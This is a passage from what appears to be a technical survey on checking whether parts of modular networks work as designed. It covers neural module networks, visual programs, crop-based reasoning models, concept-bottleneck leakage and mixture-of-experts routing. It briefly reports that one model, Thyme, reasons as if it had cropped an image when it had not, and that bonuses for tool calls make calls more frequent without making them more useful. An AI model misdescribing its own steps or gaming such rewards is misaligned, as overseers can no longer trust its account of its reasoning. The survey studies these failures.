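Poor faithfulness is not inevitable, though. Berlot-Attwell also describes a network whose modules mostly worked as intended, although one became a preprocessing step. Liu and colleagues had adapted this module network to mark the region of an image that a phrase refers to. A marked region gives more information about the intermediate steps than "true" or "false" does, which may have helped.

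### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on DROP, a dataset whose questions about text passages often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. On this dataset, the find module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. For 215 questions, the researchers marked the phrases that each module should pick out. To compute the score, a form of cross-entropy, they added up the probability on the words of each marked phrase, took the negative logarithm, and summed the results over all phrases. A lower score is better.

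If one phrase is marked, a module that gives it 90 per cent of its probability scores 0.11, and a module that gives it 1 per cent scores 4.6. With several marked phrases, even a perfect module cannot score zero, because the phrases have to share the probability. For four phrases, the best possible score is 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5. The scores can therefore rank networks on the same questions, but they do not show how close a network is to perfect.

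A network trained on answers, with programs supplied for some of the questions, scored 11.2 for its modules' outputs, where lower is better. The researchers then used simple rules to extract the numbers and dates that two of the modules should return, and trained those modules on them as well. The score fell to 6.5, and the quality of the final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The find module's score also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although that module had no labels of its own.

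Shortcuts in the network's design also reduced faithfulness. One version had an extra module that could extract the answer directly from the passage, without intermediate steps. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

The evidence on missing modules is less clear. If no module can pick the longest touchdown, the find module has to return only the longest one instead of all of them, so we would expect the network to be less faithful. Without the sorting and comparison modules, the network scored 8.4, where lower is better. Subramanian and colleagues call this a deterioration, but although it is worse than the 6.5 of the network with module supervision, it is better than 11.2.

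### Do faithful modules work better on new combinations?

Subramanian and colleagues tested three image networks to see whether modules that do their own jobs keep working in new programs. They trained on short programs and tested on long ones, trained on programs with at most one filter step and tested on programs with two or more, and held back from training all programs that combined filtering with a relation between objects. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

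The result was very different on text, where the training questions asked for maximums and "greater than" comparisons and the test questions asked for minimums and "less than" comparisons. With the right programs supplied, answer quality was 32.3 without module supervision and 78.3 with it. But the supervised network had more information to learn from, so the comparison shows that module labels helped, not that faithfulness by itself caused the gain.

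Recombining modules can also test them when nobody has labelled their outputs. Berlot-Attwell describes a network that answered questions about simple 3D scenes but failed on new types of question built from familiar parts, even with the right programs. Its modules probably did not do their intended jobs in isolation.

### The cost and quality of the labels

A low score can also come from unfamiliar objects or from the labels. In the image experiment, the find module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 on barbells, 0.22 on rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 on safety pins. The module may never have learned to recognise a safety pin, which is a different failure from taking over another module's work. Water, grass and ground are hard to draw a box around, so even a good module may disagree with the annotator. The same can happen with small objects. The relocate module, whose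 boxes covered 7 per cent of the image on average compared with 19 per cent for the find module, had a ceiling of only 0.75.

Sometimes the program makes the intended output unclear. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the supplied program looks for a brown dog, then for the tongue of a brown dog, and relates the two. Finding the tongue of a brown dog would have been enough, so it is reasonable for a network to ignore the redundant step, even though this departs from its program.

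For some components, nobody knows the right output. *Neuro-Symbolic Decoding of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a modular system that answers questions about what people saw while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Its modules are meant to connect concepts such as "holding" with patterns in the scan. Annotators can't label those patterns the way they would mark a dog in a photograph, so the system trains on answers alone, and any check of its modules has to be indirect.

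### What newer systems get wrong

A system can still reach the right answer through wrong intermediate steps, but the errors are now often in different places. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) traces the development from neural module networks to systems such as ViperGPT and VisProg, in which a language model writes a program that calls existing vision models. The object detector in such a system could already find dogs before anyone connected it to the rest, so it is less likely to become a detector of black dogs. However, the program that calls it may be wrong.

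Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, had two experienced programmers grade 100 programs that had given correct answers. Only 77 were fully correct. The abstract gives the share of incorrect programs as 33 per cent, not 23, but the smaller figure fits the paper's other results better. The researchers then generated test images with known answers and chose whichever of five candidate programs passed the most tests. This raised the share of fully correct programs to 86 per cent. The faulty share therefore fell from 23 to 14 per cent, close to the 40 per cent reduction the paper reports. Human annotators judged 75 per cent of the tests correct. The most common error was a generated image that lacked an object it should have contained.

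Existing vision models can be trained further on final answers without becoming less faithful. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, trained the models in VisProg this way. VisProg normally passes only the detector's top choice to the next step, which blocks the gradient, so they instead added up the probability of each answer over all the boxes the detector might choose. On NLVR2, accuracy rose from 73.6 to 81.2 per cent. In a manual check of 100 examples from each of three data sets, errors by the vision models fell by 6, 7 and 24 percentage points.

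This is some evidence that the 2020 result doesn't generalise to every modular system. The vision models already did roughly the right thing, and the program's logic stayed fixed during training. But the manual check traced the causes of wrong answers, so it would have missed intermediate errors that still led to a right answer.

In other systems, the model chooses its own steps. It might crop part of a large picture, examine the enlarged crop and then answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the crops showed what the question asked about. Drawing boxes for every object is expensive, so GPT-4o judged each crop instead. One crop that clearly showed any relevant object was enough to pass. This test is more lenient than the 2020 overlap rule, because a crop of half the picture might pass.

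The table gives percentages of all questions on V\*, a test of finding small objects in large pictures, and HRBench-8K, a harder test with higher-resolution pictures.

| System | V\*: right answer | V\*: right answer and relevant crop | HRBench-8K: right answer | HRBench-8K: right answer and relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
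| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

DeepEyes and CodeV have the same accuracy on V\*, but CodeV's crops are relevant much more often. Thyme rarely crops anything, and often reasons as if it had cropped an image when it hasn't. It doesn't seem to need crops on V\*, because *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that its accuracy there is 83.8 per cent without tools.

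The training rewards explain part of this. Some systems receive a bonus whenever a correct answer comes with a tool call, and *FaithEyes* (2026) argues that this makes the calls more frequent but not more useful. Hou and colleagues instead rewarded CodeV for crops that a judge model found relevant. This is the 2020 remedy of supervising intermediate outputs, except that a model replaces the human annotator. Some of CodeV's advantage may come from training against a judge that used nearly the same criterion as the test.

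*Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) uses only the final answer as its training signal. It first trains the part that selects evidence while holding the part that reasons about it fixed, then does the reverse. This makes it clearer which part should change after an error, but it does not guarantee that each part does its intended job. In the two-weight network, holding v at 1 and training w gives w = 6, which solves the task even though both weights are wrong.

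The same gap appears when models explain their reasoning in words. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found only a weak link between whether a model's final answer was right and whether its reasoning steps matched the picture.

Scoring each step separately can show where a system goes wrong. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,200 visual problems. The models could ask a separate image editor to highlight an object or draw a line, then continue from the edited picture. A judge model scored whether the request was relevant, whether the edit matched the request and whether the later reasoning used the result. The requests were usually relevant, and editing was the weakest step. GPT-5.5 solved 50.2 per cent of the problems by reasoning in text, 48.0 per cent when it planned edits that nobody carried out, and 44.6 per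 cent when it received the edited pictures. At least for this model, the further drop with edited pictures is consistent with a fault in the editor.

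## Checking what else a component passes on

A component can give the right output for every input and still break its design if that output also carries extra information, a problem called leakage. Researchers have studied leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The encoder in such a model reads a picture and gives each concept on a fixed list, such as "yellow wings" or "hooked beak", a score between 0 and 1. The predictor uses only these scores to name the species. A person should then be able to see from the scores why the model chose a species, and to correct a wrong score to get a better answer.

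The training pictures need labels for both the species and the concepts. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, then the predictor learns from the encoder's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together from the end-task loss plus λ times a concept loss.

### A message in the second decimal place

Suppose two equally common species both have yellow wings, and "yellow wings" is the only concept on the list. Someone who knew only that a bird has yellow wings could only guess its species, and would be right half the time. But the encoder could give every bird of the first species a score of 0.80 and every bird of the second 0.81. Both scores round to 1, so the concept is right for every bird. The predictor can compute 2,000 × (score − 0.805), which gives −10 for the first species and 10 for the second. The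 usual final step turns these numbers into probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.99995 for the second species, so the model is always right about the species too.

Joint training rewards a model for encoding the species in a concept's score. For a concept that is present, the concept loss is −ln(score). If every bird scores 0.81, the concept loss is 0.211 and the end-task loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Lowering the first species' score to 0.80 raises the average concept loss by 0.006, to 0.217, and removes almost all of the end-task loss. With λ = 1, the total loss falls by about 0.69. A larger λ gives the concept loss more weight, but a smaller gap between the scores would still identify the species while raising the concept loss less. Ten scores from 0.80 to 0.89 distinguish ten species, and two concepts with ten scores each distinguish 100.

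### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts. They also trained joint models that each had only one of the ten concepts, and compared each with a predictor given that concept's true value. With only the tenth concept, the typical error was 0.80 for the predictor and 0.44 for the joint model. The joint models' errors stayed between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever concept they had, while the predictors' errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The choice of concept therefore made little difference to the joint models, which must have been using other information from the X-ray.

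Training the two parts separately removed most of this advantage, and Margeloiu and colleagues recommended independent training. But for nine of the ten concepts, the sequentially trained models still had slightly lower errors than the true-concept predictors, by up to 0.09.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more directly that sequential training can leak information. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The encoder learned the concepts before the predictor was trained, so it was not optimised to distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet the predictor was right 69 per cent of the time, compared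 with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The scores leaked information about which digit each image showed because they measured how much the image resembled a 4 or a 5, and some digits look more like a 4 than others do. Scores can therefore leak information even when training doesn't reward it. A confidence score will usually carry some information about the rest of the input.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, and found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This fault differs from leakage because it concerns which parts of the image the encoder uses, not what it passes on. The evidence for it is also weaker, because they suspected that saliency methods may not suit these models.

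### Surplus accuracy

The simplest test for leakage is to train a separate predictor on the true concepts and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the model is more accurate, it must be using other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0), where ACC_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. In the example with two species, Λ is 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points.

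They applied the test to FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten equally common classes. Their concepts sort the classes into six groups, such as "tops" for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The best predictor using only these concepts can get just one class per group right, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 91.2 per cent, which makes Λ about 31 points.

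Mahinpei and colleagues built a case in which the ceiling is just as easy to calculate. The answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent, evenly balanced concepts are true, but the model's list includes only two of them. Half the time these two agree, which settles the answer. Otherwise the model has to guess, so the ceiling is 75 per cent. The paper puts it at about 83 per cent, but a predictor trained on the true values of those two concepts scored 75. The bottleneck model scored over 90 when the concept loss had a low weight. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept and the units for the other two still leaked extra information.

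A positive Λ is good evidence of leakage, but a Λ of zero is weak evidence against it. In CUB, a widely used set of bird photographs, the 112 concepts together identify the species perfectly, so ACC_optimal is 100 per cent and Λ is zero whatever extra information the scores carry. The comparison also showed no surplus for the X-rays when the models had all ten concepts, because the true-concept predictor's error was 0.16 and the joint model's was 0.42. Mistakes about the concepts can hide leakage too. Suppose the true concepts allow 90 per cent accuracy, the model's concept errors would reduce this to 80, and leakage raises it to 88. Λ is still zero because 88 is below 90.

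The test can also wrongly indicate leakage if the reference predictor is too weak. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a linear classifier. If the answer were the XOR of two concepts, a linear classifier would get at most three of the four combinations right, so a model that computed XOR using only those concepts would appear to have 25 points of leakage.

When the concepts are too informative for the test to work, one can leave some out and retrain, as Margeloiu and colleagues did. The result then applies to the training method, not to the network someone intends to use.

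### Shuffled concept labels

Another test is to train the model on meaningless concept labels. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026), Park shuffled the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a truck might have the labels of a frog, and retrained each model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the picture or its class, so the accuracy of a model that decides from the concepts alone should fall to chance, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

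The label-free concept bottleneck model needs no human concept labels. A language model generates the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, supplies the training values. The bottleneck model scored 65.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 with shuffled values and 64.8 per cent in a separate experiment with the right values, so its accuracy hardly depended on what the concepts meant. With shuffled values, a "hard" model, whose predictor receives only zeros and ones, scored 1.0 per cent. So did Park's own latent-class model, which also uses zeros and ones but learns which concepts tend to occur together. A stochastic model, which represents the links between concepts differently, leaked slightly and scored 5.0 per cent.

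The label-free model probably leaked so much because it passes on 892 continuous scores. An earlier experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows how much information meaningless scores can preserve. They drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated being on one side of each boundary as a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, where chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

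| Random concepts | Accuracy from true values, 0 or 1 (%) | Accuracy from the encoder's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A model that falls to chance could still leak information when trained on real labels, because shuffling also changes what the encoder learns. In sequential training, an encoder trained on shuffled labels has no real pattern to find, so it may give nearly every picture the same score. With real labels, it would learn scores that vary with the picture, as the score for "is a 4" did, and those could leak information. Like the test with fewer concepts, this test is run on a retrained model.

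### Measuring the information

Information theory gives a more general definition of leakage that doesn't depend on accuracy. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example with two species, the true concept is always 1, so it gives 0 bits about the species, while the score gives 1 bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it carries more information about another concept than the true concept does, as when the score for "yellow wings" reveals the shape of the beak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) develops a measure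 of each form.

For continuous scores, researchers have to estimate mutual information, and they use gradient descent to do it. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) chose properties that were not on the concept list, such as the colour of a wall. For each property, they trained one small classifier to predict it from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the network's internal values. Leakage is the share of the property's total uncertainty that adding the internal values removes.

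The table compares an ordinary network, a concept bottleneck model and a stricter version that Almudévar and colleagues designed. In the two sets of simple scenes, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task is to name an object's shape.

| Data | Leakage, ordinary network (%) | Leakage, bottleneck model (%) | Leakage, strict version (%) | Task accuracy, bottleneck model (%) | Task accuracy, strict version (%) |
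|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |

On both sets of simple scenes, every model got every concept right, so comparing the concepts with their true values would have found no fault. But when the strict version removed the extra information, accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to 30 per cent or less. Most of the ordinary bottleneck model's success therefore came from information that was not on the list. On Shapes3D, that model also kept about 21 per cent of the information about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task.

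Almudévar and colleagues argue that the name "bottleneck" was never accurate. The concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept but not to exclude anything else, so a unit could in principle encode the whole picture and still satisfy the loss. Their strict version adds a penalty when a unit's value can't be predicted from its concept alone. With this penalty, the 0.80 and 0.81 in the earlier example would move towards a single value.

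The method can find only information that someone has thought to look for and has labels for. Even then, a low result may mean that the small classifier failed to extract information that was there. A high result shows that the information is present, but not that the predictor uses it.

### Correcting a concept by hand

To test whether the predictor uses a concept as intended, the tester replaces the encoder's score for that concept with the true value and checks whether the final answer improves. If the model passes on continuous scores, the tester usually uses the 5th percentile of that unit's values for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

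If the high value were 0.95 in the example with two species, correcting "yellow wings" would set every bird's score to 0.95. The predictor would then always name the second species, and its accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 per cent, although the tester had only replaced correct scores with more confident ones. Similarly, the leaky model's accuracy on FashionMNIST fell from 91 per cent to the 60 per cent that the true concepts allow as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more concepts.

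Park compared three models before and after correcting 50 randomly chosen concepts, out of 143 on CIFAR-10 and 892 on CIFAR-100.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before → after (%) | CIFAR-100, before → after (%) | CIFAR-100 with shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 86.7 → 77.8 | 64.8 → 61.2 | 65.3 |
| Hard | 86.8 → 89.3 | 62.0 → 64.0 | 1.0 |
| Latent-class | 87.7 → 89.9 | 65.5 → 67.5 | 1.0 |

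The label-free model got worse and the other two improved, which agrees with the shuffling test. The drop alone would be less convincing, because the label-free model never had a "true" score to restore. The tester has to choose a replacement, such as the average score of training pictures that have the concept, and some of the damage may come from values that do not fit together. The shuffling test doesn't have this problem, and the two results together are strong evidence that the label-free model leaks.

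However, a model may leak information even if correcting its concepts improves its accuracy. Park's stochastic model scored five times chance with shuffled labels, yet its accuracy rose when all its concepts were corrected. Correcting the concepts can help accuracy more than losing a little leaked information hurts it.

A worse answer after correcting a concept doesn't always mean leakage. Suppose a predictor counts how many of two markings a bird has. The bird has the first marking but not the second, and the encoder reports the reverse. The predictor still gets the right count, 1. Correcting only the first concept changes the count to 2, which is wrong, and correcting the second as well brings it back to 1. The count was right at first because the two errors cancelled out, and nothing leaked. A tester should therefore check the answer with all the concepts corrected before blaming leakage.

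### Do hard concepts leak less?

Published accounts disagree on whether rounding concepts to 0 or 1 reduces leakage. Sinha and Zhang (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that hard (rounded) concepts leak significantly more than soft ones (continuous scores), and they credit the finding to Mahinpei and colleagues. But Mahinpei and colleagues' paper reports the opposite. In its experiment with random concepts, soft scores gave higher accuracy than hard values for every number of concepts tested, and the gap grew from 3 points with one concept to 14 with 100.

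Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard concepts can carry more information than one would expect, since the true values of 100 random ones allowed 78 per cent accuracy. If leakage means information beyond the true concept, only the further 14 points are leakage. The warning is about the choice of concepts, because a long list can identify the answer even if every item on it is meaningless.

On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that two models with hard concepts each had 24.2 per cent accuracy on the task, compared with 99.9 for the ordinary model, so rounding had blocked nearly all of the extra information. Their leakage measurements do not reflect this because they describe the internal values before rounding, and the predictor receives only the rounded values. Before rounding, the hard models leaked 28.2 and 24.3 per cent, close to the ordinary model's 28.1.

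A hard concept can leak information only through its errors, because a correct one carries exactly what the true concept does. It might, for example, report "no yellow wings" for one of the two species. Comparing the concepts with their true values would expose such an error, but not information that a soft concept carries in the difference between 0.80 and 0.81. Park's hard model got 95.15 per cent of the concepts right on CUB, which still leaves about five errors among the 112 concepts for each bird, and the pattern of those errors could in principle carry information about the species.

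Soft scores don't always leak measurably either. Kalampalikis and colleagues built a soft model in which each class receives only the concepts a person has linked to it. On FashionMNIST it scored about 57 per cent, 3 points below the ceiling, so Λ was zero. Because of that gap, the model could still have leaked a little without the test detecting it. A version without those restrictions scored 90 per cent.

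### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are rarely complete. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm, but calls it benign if the model stays accurate and people can still correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the complaint that leakage makes a model uninterpretable too vague to test without a definition of interpretability, and so measures how accurate the answers and the concepts are, and whether the answers improve as people correct more concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that a model may leak misleading cues that fail on new data, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

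Critics of leakage instead measure whether the concepts account for the answer. Both sides can be right about the same model. If a component is supposed to pass on only its concept, any leakage is a failure, even if it is useful. But a model that leaks can still work as designed if the design is only meant to make corrections help, and they do.

Whether they do depends partly on where the extra information sits. In the two-species example, it sits in the score that a correction overwrites. If a separate unit carried it, someone could correct "yellow wings" without erasing it. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes two related conditions for benign leakage. The model should keep all the information in the input that helps with the answer but is missing from the concepts, and the information about each concept should stay in the part that a correction replaces. The paper also proposes training the model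 to answer well when all its concepts have their true values.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, showed in October that these conditions are not enough. Espinosa Zarlenga is a coauthor, so the paper revises the proposal as much as it rebuts it. They study models with a separate unit for extra information, which stays fixed when someone corrects a concept. The predictor may have learned to use that unit to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the encoder misreads a concept in 10 of 100 pictures, and in those ten the extra unit makes the predictor reverse its usual answer, so that all 100 answers are right. Correcting the concept in those ten pictures makes their answers wrong, because the extra unit still causes the reversal.

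Their theorem gives, for any error rate p below one half, a case in which the encoder misreads a concept with probability p, the second condition holds exactly, and the first fails only by an amount that shrinks to zero with p. Correcting the concept can still increase the average squared error by any amount, because squared error has no upper limit. In this case, a correction changes the answer only where the encoder misread the concept, so the share of right answers can't fall by more than p.

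In practice, people will correct a few concepts, not hundreds. Verghese and colleagues found that training for the case where every concept is correct reduced harm in that case, but did not reliably prevent it when people corrected only some concepts. Harm was more common when the concept list was less complete. Penalizing every correction that made the answer worse substantially reduced this harm without lowering accuracy. A test that corrects all the concepts would have missed most of the harm, so tests should also correct small sets like those users would choose.

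## Measuring whether modules divide the work

Every unit in a concept bottleneck model has a name and a correct output. Other designs leave training to determine how the modules divide the work, so a tester can measure only that division. These designs add a router, which sets how much each module contributes for each input. Training may produce collapse, in which the router hardly uses some modules and others take over their work. It may also produce a lack of specialisation, in which the router uses every module but does not give them different parts of the task.

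### Tasks with a known division

It is easiest to judge whether modules divide the work when the task has obvious parts. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built tasks out of explicit rules. In the simplest version, each input consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label that says which rule to apply. Each rule multiplies the two numbers by its own fixed coefficients and adds the results. For example, if the first rule is x₁ + x₂ and the second is 3x₁ − x₂, then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 give 3 under the first rule and 1 under the second. Other versions apply rules to the items of a sequence. Each modular network had as many modules as the task had rules, so in the ideal division each module handles a different rule.

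The study compared four types of network with roughly equal numbers of weights.

| Network | How it weights its modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has only one module |
| Modular | It learns the weighting from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | It learns the weighting from the rule label alone |
| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The experimenters fix it, with one module per rule |

In the two types that learn their routing, the network sums the modules' outputs, weighted by shares that add up to 1. Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, each type in the table can do everything that the types below it can. A modular network could weight its modules without using the two numbers, and give all the weight to the module that matches the rule. If it doesn't learn to do this, the cause is its training, not its structure.

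The researchers trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, generating new examples at every step so that no network could memorise its data. GT-Modular networks learned faster and performed best in most comparisons, both on familiar inputs and on inputs with a wider spread or a different sequence length. Networks that learned their own routing beat the monolithic ones only narrowly, and fell further behind the ideal division as the number of rules grew. With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well as the others and sometimes better.

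Showing the router only the rule label helped, but modular-op networks still fell short of the ideal, probably because every module also receives the label. A single module with enough capacity can learn two rules and use the label to switch between them, and the end-task loss is then as low as if two modules had each learned one rule.

Mittal and colleagues got these results with generic training settings, which they did not tune for each network. Their learned routers also blended all the modules, whereas many practical systems pick only a few for each input, which could reduce or worsen collapse.

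### Computing collapse and specialisation

Suppose a task has four equally common rules, and a trained network sends rule 1 to module 1, rule 2 to module 2, and rules 3 and 4 to module 4. The four modules' shares of the work are then 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2.

Mittal and colleagues define two measures of collapse. With R modules, worst-case collapse is 1 minus R times the smallest share. Here it is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the highest possible value. Average collapse adds up how far each module falls below an equal share:

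C = R/(R − 1) × Σ max(0, 1/R − share)

Only module 3 falls short, by 1/4, so the result is 4/3 × 1/4 = 1/3.

Specialisation is measured using the mutual information between the rule and the module. In this example the rule determines the module, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about which module will be active. Modules 1, 2 and 4 contribute half a bit each, for a total of 1.5 bits. With one module per rule, the total would be 2 bits. Inverse mutual information is 1 minus the ratio of the actual total to this 2-bit total, or 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. The actual total is half a bit lower because module 4 is active half the time, and its activity is not enough to tell whether the rule was 3 or 4.

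Lower is better for all three measures, but they can disagree:

| Routing | Average collapse | Worst-case collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules 3 and 4 both use module 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Modules 1 and 2 split rules 1 and 2 evenly, and modules 3 and 4 do the same with rules 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every module does a quarter of every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
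| One module does everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network can therefore avoid collapse completely without specialising at all, as random routing did in the experiments. Trained routers specialised more than random ones but also collapsed more. Both collapse and lack of specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew.

Two further measures of specialisation are alignment and adaptation. Alignment measures the distance from the routing to the closest one-to-one assignment of rules to modules. In the example, moving one rule from module 4 to module 3 would make the assignment one-to-one. Adaptation measures whether the modules' shares of the work match the rules' frequencies when some rules are more common than others. If rules 1 to 4 have frequencies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the modules' shares become 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.7. When both are sorted from smallest to largest, the shares differ from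 the frequencies by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to a score of 0.6. If each rule had its own module, the score would be 0.

All five measures describe the routing, which may not match what the modules contribute. The network multiplies each module's output by its routing weight, so a module with a weight of 0.1 and an output ten times as large has as much influence as one with a weight of 1. As in the two-weight network, the result depends only on the product.

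Modules can also interfere with one another even when the routing is selective. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) compares two routed models on a task whose hidden causes the experimenters know. The models are equally accurate, and in both, the choice of modules carries about three nats (4.3 bits) of information about the cause, enough to single out one of 20 equally likely causes. In one model the modules write their outputs into the same coordinates, while in the other each module has its own. Removing one module's part of the output affected a narrower set of causes in the model with separate coordinates, a difference that the routing statistics alone would not have revealed.

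### Experts in language models

The most widely used routed networks are mixture-of-experts language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents a token by a list of numbers called its hidden state. An ordinary layer passes every hidden state through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. This lets the model have many more weights without doing much more computation per token. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128, and both use eight per token.

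The router keeps a list of weights for each expert and scores the expert by multiplying each number in the hidden state by the matching weight and adding the results. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and three experts have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their scores are 2, 1 and −2. A router that selects two experts picks the first two, and applying softmax to their scores gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer then adds the two experts' outputs in those proportions.

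The word "expert" suggests that one network knows law and another biology, but nothing in this procedure assigns subjects. Designers mostly intervene to prevent collapse, because an unchecked router tends to send tokens to a shrinking set of experts. A common remedy is a load-balancing loss:

L = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the loss is 1. It is 1.5 if the shares and probabilities are both 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2, as in the earlier example, and 4 if one expert receives everything. But the loss is also 1 if every expert receives a random quarter of the tokens, so it rewards even use whether or not the experts specialise.

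Some specialisation can still arise from gradient descent itself. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) show in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that when a router sends a token to an expert, the gradient changes both the router's weights for that expert and the expert's input weights along the direction of the token's hidden state. Both sets of weights therefore accumulate a record of the same tokens. To check whether experts use what the router selects for, Ahrac and colleagues kept the selection fixed and removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along the direction of the router's weights for that expert. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing each of 32 comparison directions.

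The load-balancing loss interferes with this record because it changes every expert's router weights in response to every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion weights each, one with the loss and one that balanced its load by slightly raising the selection scores of underused experts, which sends no gradient to the router. They then measured the cosine similarity between different experts' router weights, which is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages in three layers were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it.

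Similar router weights do not prove Ahrac and colleagues' conclusion that the loss erodes specialisation. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding 3 to every number gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96. But this changes any token's two scores by the same amount, so the router's choice stays the same. The model with the loss also had a second penalty on its router scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of load balancing.

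### What do the experts specialise in?

Several 2026 studies of trained models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against subject specialists. The researchers sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine fields such as mathematics and law, and recorded which experts three models preferred in each. In OLMoE, they compared the top eight experts for every pair of fields, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.87, whereas two random sets of eight would give about 0.07. A small "standing committee" of experts received much of the routing weight in every field. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 per cent of the routing weight.

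This is good evidence that the models do not use separate groups of modules for law and mathematics at the end of an exam question. It is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the main measurements come from the last token of each question. If the questions all end the same way, for example with a request for the answer, that token may be the same whatever the subject. The researchers also report supporting results on web text.

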